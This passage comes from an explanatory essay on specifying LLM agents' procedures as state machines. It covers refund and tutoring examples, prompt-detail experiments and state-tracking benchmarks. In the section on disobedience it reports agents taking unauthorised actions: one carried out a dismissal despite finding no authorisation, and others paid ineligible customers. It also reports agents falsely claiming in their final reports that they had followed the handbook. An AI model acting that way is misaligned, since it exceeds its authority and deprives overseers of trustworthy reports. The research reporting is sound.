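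*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such wording using Amazon's real return policy, which accepts items in "unused condition" but doesn't define the term for each product. The study combined 40 return requests with 10 customer personalities and gave the resulting 400 scenarios to GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two open models. Each scenario had seven possible outcomes, including a full refund, a replacement and a refusal. All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2 percent of scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3 percent. Two runs of the same model agreed 28.6 to 69.5 percent of the time, depending on the model.

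The simulated customer's messages also varied from run to run, so the wording doesn't account for all of this. But two people who judged ten of the requests without seeing any model's answer also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. Giving the agent an exact rule for each ambiguity raised its average score for following the policy by 0.26 on a five-point scale. This fairly small gain suggests that clearer rules solve only part of the problem.

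### Scope, repetition and stopping

Suppose step 2 of the numbered prompt contains the sentence "If the customer asks for a person, transfer them." This could apply only in step 2, which fills one cell, (VERIFY, asks for a person), or throughout the conversation, which fills the whole column. If it applies only in step 2, a customer who asks in DECIDE may just hear the question about the reason again. The original table is unambiguous because it repeats "HUMAN; transfer" in all three rows.

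A similar question about scope affected two of the airline tasks. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate to a customer with a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Cao points out that changing or cancelling could be a prerequisite or just the typical situation. The customers in these tasks wanted compensation without doing either. The correct result in the answer key was a certificate, but the three models consistently treated changing or cancelling as a prerequisite and matched the key in 1 of 24 runs.

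"If you can't find the order, stay in this step" could mean that the agent waits for the customer to send another number, or that it begins the step again and repeats its question. Both readings lead to the same next state, but they differ in the output function λ. The table's entry, "START; ask for the order number again", specifies the second reading. The difference matters more when a step begins with an action. If VERIFY began by emailing a security code, starting it again would send a second code and might cancel the first.

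The rule "You can only issue a refund once per order" also leaves unclear whether the agent may try again if the payment system returns an error. Cao found the same ambiguity in τ²-Bench's retail policy, where certain tools "can only be called once per order". The refund table doesn't resolve it, because the machine moves to PAID in the same step as the refund call. The table needs another state, PAYING, with the entries (PAYING, refund succeeded) → PAID and (PAYING, refund failed) → HUMAN. A shop that wants the agent to try again would change the second entry. Agents can also repeat steps they have already finished even when the rule is clear, but that is a separate problem.

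Finally, the text can leave unclear when the conversation ends. If the agent is told "After the refund, ask if there is anything else you can help with", a customer might answer that a mug in the same order was broken too. Either PAID is final and the agent shouldn't handle another refund, or the agent should go back to START. The original table treats PAID as final. A shop can allow further requests by adding (PAID, new request) → START, but it then loses the guarantee of at most one refund per conversation. Agents can also stop too early. Most of the agents in Context2Agent Bench failed with self-correcting customers because they paid out or closed the chat as soon as the customer named a booking, before the customer could confirm or correct it.

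### Unclear instructions and disobedience

An agent can make a wrong move because the text did not determine the behaviour or because the model disobeyed the text. To separate the two, let R(q, i) be the set of moves that a careful reader could defend from the text, given state q and input i. If R contains more than one move, the text is underspecified at that point, and an agent that picks any of them has complied. An agent disobeys when its move is outside R. For the cracked kettle, R contains both a refund and a transfer, but an agent that promises a £50 voucher has disobeyed on either reading. Borkakoty and colleagues similarly define an ambiguous task as one with at least two plausible outcomes.

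*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of disobedience. Its benchmark has 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. One handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice president who is not one of them emails an order for an immediate dismissal, so the only correct response is to hold the request and escalate it. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead anyway.

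The best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at its maximum reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2 percent of runs in July 2026. In one of the less obvious failures, on a finance task, Claude Opus 4.8 found that a junior analyst had approved his own expense, but then confused him with the company's controller and cleared it. Almost all the failed runs ended with a confident report that the agent had followed the handbook, so a company can't rely on the agent's own account to find these failures.

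Context2Agent Bench also suggests that a complete specification isn't enough. Most failures occurred when the agent already had the rule it needed. About four in ten of the benchmark's airline tickets failed even when no rule was missing, sometimes because the agent never asked for a detail that decided the case. When ineligible customers politely asked for an exception, roughly nine in ten agents paid them, often even though their instructions included the rule against it.

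The opposite mistake is to blame the model for a gap in the text. Cao attributes a failure to the policy if the agent relied on a particular clause, the clause is ambiguous or doesn't address the situation, and a competent person could have made the same decision. Seven of the 50 airline tasks met this test. The three models succeeded in 37 percent of runs on those tasks and 51 percent on the rest, and each model's results varied more between repeated runs on the seven tasks. GPT-5 had the largest difference in success rate, with 32.1 percent on the seven tasks and 64.5 percent on the rest. Some of the difference comes from how the tasks were selected, because tasks that every model always passed could not meet the test. Still, it's hard to see why the best of the three models would have the largest difference if these tasks were merely difficult.

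It is sometimes unclear whether an agent has violated its specification, because the prompt doesn't say how binding an instruction is. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to use a calculator tool but does a simple sum itself and gets it right. If the instruction was only advice, the agent did nothing wrong. Designers can avoid this ambiguity by using the keywords MUST and SHOULD consistently.

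A shop can look for underspecified cells by running the same conversation several times on several models and checking where the moves differ. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) did this on a large scale with the documents that set out how AI companies want their models to behave. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that high disagreement in that study strongly predicted problems in the specification. Agreement is less informative because, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) explains, models share training data and defaults, so they can all make the same mistake. In the airline certificate case, the three models agreed with one another but almost never with the answer key.

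Another model can't reliably determine which fault occurred. In the 2025 study, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification. Claude found problems in 48.1 percent of them, and the other two each found problems in about 36 percent. Any two judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the responses.

### Building state machines from prose

Another way to find out what prose conveys badly is to reverse the task, by asking a model to turn a description into a state machine and comparing the result with one that experts drew. In *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models*, Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues (2026) did this with eight systems from a university course, such as a dishwasher and a chess clock. In *LLM-Based Automated State Machine Generation and Assessment*, Abdelrahman Ibrahim, Miller and colleagues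 repeated the exercise with a newer model and nine systems, and also tried a second prompt that asked the model to review its first attempt for common errors. The scores are F1 in percent, with the experts' machines as the standard.

| Element | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 80.4 | 89.9 | 86.1 | 92.8 |
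| Transitions | 57.4 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 93.1 |
| Guards | 23.5 | 56.5 | 68.1 | 85.8 |
| Actions | 0.0 | 16.3 | 66.7 | 81.5 |

The two studies scored their machines differently, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but the order within each column is informative. States score well, while guards and actions score lowest for every model. In the refund agent, the guards are the conditions for paying and the action is the payment itself.

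The errors were mostly omissions. With one prompt, 90.4 percent of the guards that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote were correct, but it found only 54.7 percent of those in the experts' machines. Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues explain that descriptions often leave guards and actions implicit, so the model has to infer them. But the model must also have overlooked some guards that it could have recovered from the text, because the review raised the share found to 79.8 percent without adding any information about the systems.

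In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) largely remove the first cause by using exact descriptions. They asked GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to build machines that accept precisely the right strings of letters. The models solved 84 to 90 percent of problems that were already available online, but only 21 to 59 percent of new ones. One expression required at least two letters, ending with a. A model shortened this to "ending with a", which wrongly accepts the single letter a.

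Many of the new problems were deeply nested formulas, unlike a refund policy, and building a machine is a different task from following one. Much stronger models have also appeared since. Even so, the results show that a model can misread a specification that has only one possible meaning.

### Dijkstra's objection

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) argued against programming in ordinary language. He pointed out that an interface adds work as well as dividing it, because communicating across it takes effort, and a badly chosen interface can create more work on both sides. He therefore disputed the idea that people's lives would become easier if machines carried more of the burden of communication. He favoured "narrow interfaces", which in practice means a small set of permitted messages with fixed meanings.

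Dijkstra argues mainly that a formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, and that those rules exclude a great deal of nonsense. Programming languages had already turned many silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong answers. By contrast, he says the "naturalness" of ordinary language comes down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". In an earlier note, he made a similar point about code that looks like English. The familiar words will mislead a reader who knows the problem but not programming, and that reader will probably be satisfied on recognising the problem.

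He also argued from history, claiming for example that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial. This is less convincing, since many other things could have held Greek mathematics back. His argument about errors is much stronger, and the rules for damaged items and old orders illustrate it well. The grid immediately exposes a conflict and a missing case in them, even though both rules sound sensible and a manager would probably approve them.

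Dijkstra guessed that if people had only ever been able to instruct computers in ordinary language, computer science would have consisted mainly of working back to a formal system. Prompt writers are now doing something like this with numbered steps, capitalised MUSTs and FASTRIC's seven elements, which all bring back parts of a formal notation.

One reply is that Dijkstra had in mind a machine that follows nonsensical instructions exactly, whereas a capable reader fills gaps sensibly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistic research that treats leaving things unsaid as a common feature of human language. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *What Prompts Don't Say*, developers also leave things out of prompts because they expect models to fill the gaps with common sense.

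Yang and colleagues tested this expectation with 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They left half of the requirements out of each prompt and measured how often GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met them anyway. In 41.1 percent of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The share of such cases was 70.7 percent for format requirements but 22.9 percent for conditional ones. Almost every requirement in a transition table is conditional, so the refund agent's requirements fall mostly in the worst category.

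The guesses were also less stable. When a new version of a model replaced an old one, large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. These models are old, and o3-mini already guessed more than Llama did, so current models presumably do better. But even a model that reads better can't determine whether this particular shop counts a failed payment as its one refund, because somebody at the shop has to decide that.

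The reply therefore works best where sensible readers would all do the same thing and a mistake is easy to correct. For example, the agent can tell a customer how long refunds take even if the table has no cell for that question. Dijkstra's objection holds where sensible readers would act differently, or where the action is hard to undo, as with a payment.

The narrow interface can also be the set of tools through which the model acts, rather than the prompt. In τ²-Bench's retail domain, the software rejects further changes once an agent has modified an order, so the ambiguity in "once per order" never affected a result. Cao found that none of the 114 retail tasks was affected by unclear policy, compared with seven of the 50 airline tasks, where the software checks less. The airline's rules are also more complicated, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the tools.

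## How much detail the prompt should give: an experiment with a tutoring agent

In November 2025, Jin tested whether filling gaps in the prompt with more of the procedure would prevent wrong moves by the kindergarten maths tutor. Jin used four prompts with increasing detail and three models, and measured how far each conversation got before the tutor broke the procedure. For one of the models, the most detailed prompt gave the worst results.

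### Four prompts and one script

The student picks EASY or HARD problems and types MORE or CHANGE after each one. The shortest prompt, L1, has about 65 words. It tells the tutor to offer EASY or HARD, ask one question, and then offer MORE or CHANGE. L2 numbers the actions, fixes the wording of the feedback, and explains what MORE and CHANGE do. L3 puts easy and hard problems in separate blocks with jumps between them, much like the numbered version of the refund prompt. L4 has about 260 words and tells the tutor to wait after each question and to offer MORE or CHANGE with exact wording. It ends with three "Critical Rules", which forbid giving answers away, forbid extra steps or commentary, and specify how to handle invalid commands.

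Every conversation followed the same script of 21 turns, 11 by the tutor and 10 by the student. A run ends at the tutor's first violation, and the score is the number of turns before it divided by 21. Student turns always count as correct, so a tutor that fails at turn 11 scores 10/21, or 0.48. The last column of this table gives the score for a first violation at each of the tutor's turns.

| Student's message | Correct response | Score if the tutor fails here |
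|---|---|---|
| (start) | offer EASY or HARD | 0.00 |
| EASY | first easy question | 0.10 |
| 5 | mark the answer; offer MORE or CHANGE | 0.19 |
| more | second easy question | 0.29 |
| a correct answer | mark the answer; offer MORE or CHANGE | 0.38 |
| change | first hard question | 0.48 |
| a wrong answer | mark the answer; offer MORE or CHANGE | 0.57 |
| yes | offer MORE or CHANGE again | 0.67 |
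| what | offer MORE or CHANGE again | 0.76 |
| change | third easy question | 0.86 |
| a correct answer | mark the answer; offer MORE or CHANGE | 0.95 |

Jin ran each prompt 20 times on each model, always in a new chat, for a total of 240 runs. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, ChatGPT-5 (GPT-5 as offered on OpenAI's chat site) and Phi4, a small model that ran on a local computer. Only ChatGPT-5 reasoned before replying. These are the mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets. Parameters are the numbers in a model that are set during training, and their count is a common measure of its size.

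| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion parameters) | ChatGPT-5 (about 1 trillion) | Phi4 (14.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.67 (0.16) | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.59 (0.16) |
| L2 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.32 (0.27) |
| L3 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.16) | 0.52 (0.28) |
| L4 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.39 (0.26) | 0.75 (0.36) |

DeepSeek made no mistakes in 60 runs with L2, L3 and L4. ChatGPT-5 improved with each step up to L3 and then fell from 0.90 to 0.39. Phi4 did best with L4 and worst with L2, but its results varied a lot from run to run.

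Jin describes three ways in which the tutor failed:

- When the student typed "change", the tutor asked whether the student wanted to switch to HARD instead of switching.
- When the student answered the MORE-or-CHANGE question with "yes", the tutor treated it as MORE instead of asking again.
- With L4, ChatGPT-5 rejected "more" as invalid because the prompt has "MORE" in capitals.

The first two occurred across models and prompts, while the third explains ChatGPT-5's drop at L4. Jin concludes that the best level of detail depends on the model, and that each has a "Goldilocks zone" with enough structure to guide it but not so much that it interferes.

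### The prompts differ in content as well as detail

Jin treats the four prompts as versions of one state machine, but the shorter prompts leave out some of the behaviour on which the tutor is scored. Comparing the prompts with the script line by line shows this, though the paper doesn't make that comparison.

L1 never tells the tutor to evaluate an answer. A tutor that followed it word for word would respond to "5" by immediately offering MORE or CHANGE, and would score 0.19. All three models averaged far more than that, so in most runs they must have added feedback that the prompt never requested, correctly guessing that a maths tutor would give it. L1's lower scores therefore can't show that a brief description of a procedure works worse than a detailed one, because L1 describes a different procedure.

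The same is true of "yes" and "what". Only L4 specifies how to handle invalid input, so these two messages fall in blank cells at L1, L2 and L3, yet the script tests them under all four prompts. If the student has just heard "MORE at the easy level, or CHANGE to the hard level?", a reply of "yes" is ambiguous, and taking it to mean MORE is a mistake only because the script counts it as one. DeepSeek asked again every time at L2 and L3, so a model can fill this gap as Jin intended, but a tutor that fills it differently hasn't disobeyed the prompt.

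L4's rule about invalid input, by contrast, covers too much. This table gives the correct response to four possible messages in each of the five states implicit in Jin's three-state diagram.

| The tutor is waiting for | "EASY" | "5" | "more" | "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a choice of level | easy question | | | |
| an answer to an easy question | | mark it | | |
| a command, at the easy level | ask again | ask again | easy question | ask again |
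| an answer to a hard question | | mark it | | |
| a command, at the hard level | ask again | ask again | hard question | ask again |

The rule should apply only in the two rows where the tutor is waiting for a command. L4 instead lists it among the Critical Rules, which hold throughout the conversation, and defines an invalid command as one that is 'not "MORE" or "CHANGE"'. Taken literally, this puts "ask again" in every cell of the table. The tutor would reject "EASY" when the student chooses a level, every answer to a maths question, and lowercase "more". Similarly, a refund agent whose prompt defined anything other than an order number as invalid throughout the conversation could never accept the customer's email address.

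No sensible reader would apply the rule to "EASY" or to answers, and ChatGPT-5 evidently didn't in most runs, because a tutor that rejects "EASY" scores only 0.10. The model seems to have applied the rule only where it was intended, but to have treated the capital letters as a requirement. This is strange but defensible, because L4 also requires the tutor to follow the workflow "exactly", and the student's message didn't exactly match either permitted command. The test created the mismatch, because its script switches from "EASY" in capitals to "more" and "change" in lowercase.

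L3 also has "MORE" in capitals, but it has no rule about invalid commands. ChatGPT-5 averaged 0.90 with L3, so at most two of its 20 runs can have ended at "more" or earlier. The rule is therefore the most likely cause of the collapse, although L4 also adds the instructions to wait, the exact wording and the ban on commentary, and Jin didn't test them separately. A better experiment would add only that rule to L3, once as Jin wrote it and once in a narrower form: "If I have just offered MORE or CHANGE and you reply with neither, in capitals or small letters, I ask again." If the narrower rule caused no collapse, the problem would be one badly written sentence rather than too much detail.

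The levels also don't form a clean scale. For example, L2 includes an instruction for the tutor to wait after it offers the two levels, L3 omits it, and L4 restores it. The ban on giving answers away appears only in L4, even though Jin calls it the critical constraint and applies it to every run.

### A score that depends on the order of the script

Because a run ends at the first violation, the score depends heavily on when the difficult messages come. A tutor loses 0.71 points for rejecting "more" but 0.33 for misreading "yes", and the only reason for the difference is that "more" comes eight turns earlier.

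The paper doesn't list where each run ended, but the means and standard deviations give some clues. If 17 of ChatGPT-5's runs with L4 had ended at "more" and the other three had been perfect, the mean would be 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.26, as in the table. For L3, 14 perfect runs and six that ended at "yes" would give 0.90 and 0.16, which also matches. Other combinations are possible, but these fit Jin's description of the failures, which says that some L4 runs were perfect while others failed badly.

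If these reconstructions are right, and the script had used capitals for every command except the last "change", the same 17 runs would have failed at turn 19 instead of turn 7, assuming nothing else went wrong. L4 would then have averaged 0.88, almost the same as L3, even though the model would have handled lowercase commands no better. Similarly, if "yes" had come in place of the first "more", the six failed L3 runs would have scored 0.29 each, and L3's average would have dropped to 0.79.

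The share of runs without any violation doesn't depend on the order in this way. In the same reconstruction, it was 70 percent for L3 and 15 percent for L4. So ChatGPT-5 did follow L4 less reliably on this script, and the difference in mean scores, about seven times its standard error, is too large to be explained by chance. The stopping rule mainly distorts how bad each type of mistake looks. It also leaves out everything after the first mistake, so we can't tell whether a tutor that asked for confirmation at turn 11 would have followed the rest of the procedure.

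The script uses only four of the six transitions in the diagram, although Jin says that it exercises all of them. No student starts with HARD or asks for more hard questions. A prompt with an error in either transition could still get a perfect score, so DeepSeek's perfect runs don't show whether it handles those two correctly.

### How far the conclusion holds

The results support using a different prompt for each model less strongly than Jin suggests. L3 was the best prompt for ChatGPT-5 and tied for best on DeepSeek, so a designer could use it for both without lowering either score. Only Phi4 scored higher with L4 than with L3, by a little more than twice the standard error. That may be a real effect, perhaps because a small model benefits from being told what to do with "yes". Jin's suggestion that Phi4 has limits "that specification design cannot overcome" is hard to reconcile with a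 score that ranged from 0.32 to 0.75 depending on the prompt.

There is even less evidence for the abstract's stronger claim, that the best level of detail is a function of model capacity. The experiment used only one model of each size, from three different companies, so it can't separate the effect of size from the models' other differences. The pattern isn't simple either, since the largest model needed more detail than the middle one to do its best and scored lower than it with every prompt.

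Jin acknowledges that the experiment covers only one protocol and that all 240 runs were scored by hand. The paper reports no second scorer, which matters most for borderline cases. For example, a tutor might say "Great, let's try a hard one!" before the question. L4's ban on commentary would forbid this, but L1 would allow it.

Jin also used the public chat sites of DeepSeek and OpenAI. Chat sites can add their own instructions, and the operator can change the model behind them at any time, so nobody can repeat those runs exactly. A company would normally call the model from its own harness and put the procedure in the system prompt. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared placing the same 160 rules in the system prompt with placing them in the user's message. The user's message worked better for Claude Haiku, by 6.6 percentage points, and worse for Gemini Flash, by 8.7 points, with no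 clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Effects of this size are too small to explain ChatGPT-5's collapse, but they could change which of two closely matched prompts performs better.

### Evidence from other models

No one appears to have replicated the tutor experiment, on the original models or on newer ones. The closest evidence comes from studies of other tasks and from AI companies' advice to developers.

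OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* offers an explanation that fits the collapse well. It warns that contradictory or vague instructions can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because GPT-5 uses its reasoning to try to reconcile them instead of picking one at random. The guide's example is a prompt for scheduling medical appointments that instructs the agent both to look up the patient's profile before any other action and to direct patients with urgent symptoms to call 911 immediately. OpenAI fixes this by adding that the agent should skip the lookup in an emergency. As in L4, the prompt applied a rule to the whole conversation that should have applied only in some states.

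A long prompt isn't necessarily a problem for strong models. *LIFT* (2026) tested how well models meet a requirement for one section of a document when the other sections have more requirements of their own. Each step up in the number of these other requirements lowered GPT-5.5's score by 1.5 percent and had almost no effect on Kimi K3, but it lowered the much smaller GPT-5 nano's score by 5.5 percent. The tutor showed, if anything, the reverse pattern, since the longest prompt hurt the largest model most. This makes the faulty rule a better explanation for the tutor's results than L4's length.

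Extra instructions written for one model can seriously harm another's performance. In *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, about 300 lines of instructions that improved a weaker Qwen model made Claude Haiku much worse. The paper interprets this as a sign of an inverted U, in which more complex prompts help up to a point and then cause harm. But the added lines targeted Qwen's particular mistakes, so their poor fit with Haiku may have mattered more than their complexity. The paper also says that content and targeting matter more than volume.

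*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports a milder version of the same trend. A prompt with strict rules for reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 4 points, to 97 percent, but GPT-5 scored 97 percent with or without it. GPT-5 missed only three of the 100 problems without the prompt, so the prompt had little room to help. Each problem was also a single question, so the model had no conversational state to track.

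Small experiments can make it look as if each model has its own best prompt. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with a narrative prompt on the first 50 cases, but with a numbered procedure on a new set of 100. The tutor experiment has 20 runs for each combination, enough to detect a large difference on this script. But every run uses the same script, so more runs wouldn't show whether the ranking would be the same on another.

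In their current guides, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly agree that newer models need fewer procedural instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting with the smallest prompt that preserves what the product has to do, and leaving out step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". It says older prompts often specify too much because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters, but suggests replacing phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST" with ordinary wording for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which may otherwise use a tool too often. Neither guide gives measurements for these recommendations. Their exceptions also cover most of what a state machine is for, such as ensuring that the refund agent checks the customer's identity before it pays.

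Newer models may still make at least one of the tutor's mistakes, which is asking for confirmation when the request is clear. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and that unclear or conflicting guidance can make it stop early. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. A student who types "change" when there are only two levels has made a clear request, so these models might handle that turn correctly. If they did ask "Do you want to switch to HARD?", Jin's scoring would end the run at 0.48. Asking for confirmation would be useful in the refund agent just before a payment, and a designer who wants it only there has to say so in the entry for that state.

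## Whether a model can keep track of its state and look up the next one

In the tutoring experiment, a wrong move could come from the prompt, the model or the scoring. Researchers can remove most of this uncertainty by giving the model a complete machine whose inputs need no judgement. Apart from slips in writing out the answer, the model can then fail only by losing track of the current state or by looking up the wrong entry for that state.

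### What theory guarantees

*An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that transformers, the neural networks behind today's LLMs, can represent the computations of any finite state machine. In February 2026, Viriyasuthee proved an equivalence that runs both from machines to models and from models to machines.

Viriyasuthee turns a machine into a model by using the machine's states and inputs as the model's vocabulary and limiting the context window to two tokens. If the window contains VERIFY and *identity confirmed*, the model produces DECIDE. The next input then pushes out the old input, so the window again contains one state and one input.

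Viriyasuthee treats a model as a finite state machine in which every possible content of the context window is a separate state. The number of states is finite because the vocabulary and the window are both finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000 tokens give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states.

Neither direction implies that a particular model will run the refund table reliably. The first builds a model around one machine, whereas a commercial model gets its behaviour from training and has to read the refund table in its prompt. The second shows that every such model is equivalent to some machine, but that machine may not be the one in the prompt. This result also applies only to deterministic models, not to those that sample their words. Transformers can therefore follow state machines in principle, but experiments are needed to show how often they do.

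### Following a machine for up to 15 steps

*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) gave models complete Mealy machines in words and asked them to follow a sequence of inputs. Each line described one transition, with its current state, next state, input condition and output. The machines came from a public collection of small controllers, such as arbiters that decide which program may use a shared resource. They had 7 to 69 states and an average of 39 transitions, about four times as many transitions as the refund agent. The inputs were combinations of true and false signals, so the model never had to interpret a message.

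In each of 1,500 samples, the model received one machine and a run of 3 to 15 steps, and had to list the output and the next state at every step. A step counts as correct only if both are right. Step accuracy is the average share of correct steps in a run, and exact match is the share of runs with no mistakes.

| Model | Step accuracy (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 96.0 | 88.0 |
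| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 77.8 | 77.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.3 | 36.2 |

DeepSeek V3.2 got no more steps right with reasoning than without it, but completed almost twice as many runs. The scoring probably explains this, because a whole run scored zero if the scoring program couldn't read the answer or the answer left out a step. With reasoning, the model's scores for steps and for completed runs differ by only 0.4 points, so the runs it failed must have scored close to zero, as unreadable answers would. On another task in the same benchmark, 77.8 percent of its answers were readable. If the share was the same here, nearly every readable answer was completely right.

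An unreadable answer is still a failure for a harness that needs the next state, but it is less dangerous than a readable answer with the wrong state, because the harness can detect that an answer is unreadable and query the model again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also seems to have lost points partly through omissions. Of the output signals it named, 97.9 percent were correct, but it named only 65.5 percent of the required ones.

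The task is a little easier than it sounds because the sequence in the published prompt includes the machine's outputs as well as its inputs, so a model could copy the outputs and only had to work out the next state. An appendix lists only 500 samples for some models, including R1. The newest model in the table, Sonnet 4.6, dates from early 2026.

Holzer and colleagues hid some of the machine's transitions and confirmed that the models had been reading them. With three quarters hidden, the step accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning fell from 79.5 to 31.8 percent. In one example, a model found no matching transition and then treated a true signal as meeting a condition that required it to be false. The prompt demanded a next state at every step, so the model had no obvious way to reply that nothing matched. A refund agent that reaches a blank cell in its transition table has a similar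 problem unless its prompt includes a response for that case.

When the whole machine was visible, accuracy hardly depended on the number of states or the length of the run. Within this range, individual steps don't seem much harder to follow in a larger procedure.

### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. At 96 percent per step, the chance of completing a 20-step conversation without a mistake is 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44, so more than half of such conversations would contain a mistake.

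| Accuracy per step | 4 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 85% | 44% | 2% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

The conversation about the cracked kettle took four steps, but a coding agent can take hundreds. A model must get each step right 99.7 percent of the time to complete 20 steps without a mistake in 95 percent of runs.

R1's results don't fit the assumption that errors are independent. Half of the runs in TempoBench had at least three steps and the other half at least seven. If R1 got each step right 96 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it should have completed at most (0.96³ + 0.96⁷)/2, or about 82 percent, of the runs. It completed 88 percent, so its errors must have fallen in fewer runs than the formula predicts.

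One likely reason is that mistakes carry forward. A model that enters the wrong state reads its next entry from the wrong row, so a single bad lookup can make several steps wrong. Step accuracy therefore overstates how often new mistakes occur. If R1 completes 88 percent of eight-step runs, its chance of avoiding a first mistake is about 98.4 percent at each step, and it would complete 73 percent of 20-step runs instead of 44 percent.

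Errors also cluster when some conversations are harder than others. In the extreme case, all the errors fall in the same 4 percent of conversations. Step accuracy is still 96 percent, but the other 96 percent of conversations have no errors, no matter how long they are. A shop therefore can't tell from step accuracy alone how many of its customers will encounter an error.

The formula can also be too optimistic. If steps become harder as the conversation grows, accuracy on short runs overstates how well the model will do on long ones. But some state errors correct themselves. A refund agent that confuses VERIFY with DECIDE will still move to the right state if the customer asks for a person, because both rows send that input to HUMAN.

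### Longer runs

The Turing machine experiment by Lima and colleagues includes much longer runs. A Turing machine is a finite state machine with a tape of symbols, which it reads and overwrites one at a time. The current state and symbol determine the next state, the symbol to write and which way to move along the tape.

The experiment used 116 random machines with two, four or eight states, each of which stops after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 transitions. The largest machines have at most 24 pairs of state and symbol, as many as the refund table has cells. The models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. A program prompted the model for one transition at a time, and the model had to follow seven numbered steps, such as finding the state on the tape and looking up the matching entry, and explain each one. The program then checked the new tape and ended the run at the first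 mistake.

Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 transitions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best, it was below 25 percent from 60 transitions onward. Every run ends at its first mistake, so under the formula in the paper's results section, accuracy at step i is the share of runs needing at least i transitions that got the first i all correct. The paper's introduction describes Gemini's figure as the model predicting a correct transition only about a quarter of the time, which does not match the formula.

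The two readings differ greatly. If a quarter of the runs get through 60 transitions without a mistake and the risk of a mistake is constant, the model gets about 97.7 percent of individual transitions right, since 0.977⁶⁰ ≈ 0.25. This is close to the estimate for R1, although the tasks and models are different.

Some of the mistakes may have nothing to do with states. After every transition, the model has to write out the entire tape, which starts with 8 to 64 symbols, and one copying error ends the run. Longer tapes led to worse results, though the number of transitions mattered more. A refund agent has nothing comparable to copy, so it might well get through more transitions before making a mistake.

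Lima and colleagues also ran every machine both with the full history of earlier transitions and with only the instructions and the latest tape. The models did better with the history, even though the latest tape includes the current state and the history adds no necessary information. The researchers suggest that the earlier worked steps make the model more likely to get the current one right. If so, a harness that keeps only the current state may lose something useful. Gemini's runs cost $199 with the history and $71 without it.

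GPT-5.2 did better on long runs than the newer GPT-5.4. All four models ran at their default settings, which may have given them different amounts of reasoning, so the ranking is weak evidence of what each can do at its best. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes per step.

*Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) tests whether a model can track a machine's state without being given a running record of it. The model received the rules of a small machine, an initial state and a sequence of actions, and had to name only the final state. One machine described the video game character Mario with four states, and another described an enemy in a shooting game with five. Accuracy fell as the sequences got longer, especially when the model answered without reasoning step by step. Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot because the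 model could write down each state before it looked up the next, but it took about 25 times as long as running the same rules as code, which always gave the right answer.

### Working out why something happened

When an agent pays a refund by mistake, a developer wants to know which earlier inputs led to the payment. In the kettle conversation, the refund depended on a valid order number, a successful identity check and a reason within policy. The mistyped order number didn't affect the refund, because it left the agent in START.

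Holzer and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on the same machines and runs. For each output, the model had to name the smallest set of inputs necessary for it. On steps where at least one input was necessary, R1 named the right set only 32.1 percent of the time, but it scored 96.0 percent when following the machine forwards. Sonnet 4.6 named the right set 32.8 percent of the time, and the other models 21 to 25 percent. *RFCLLM* (2026), a benchmark on network protocols, includes similar backward questions, such as which states could have come before the current one.

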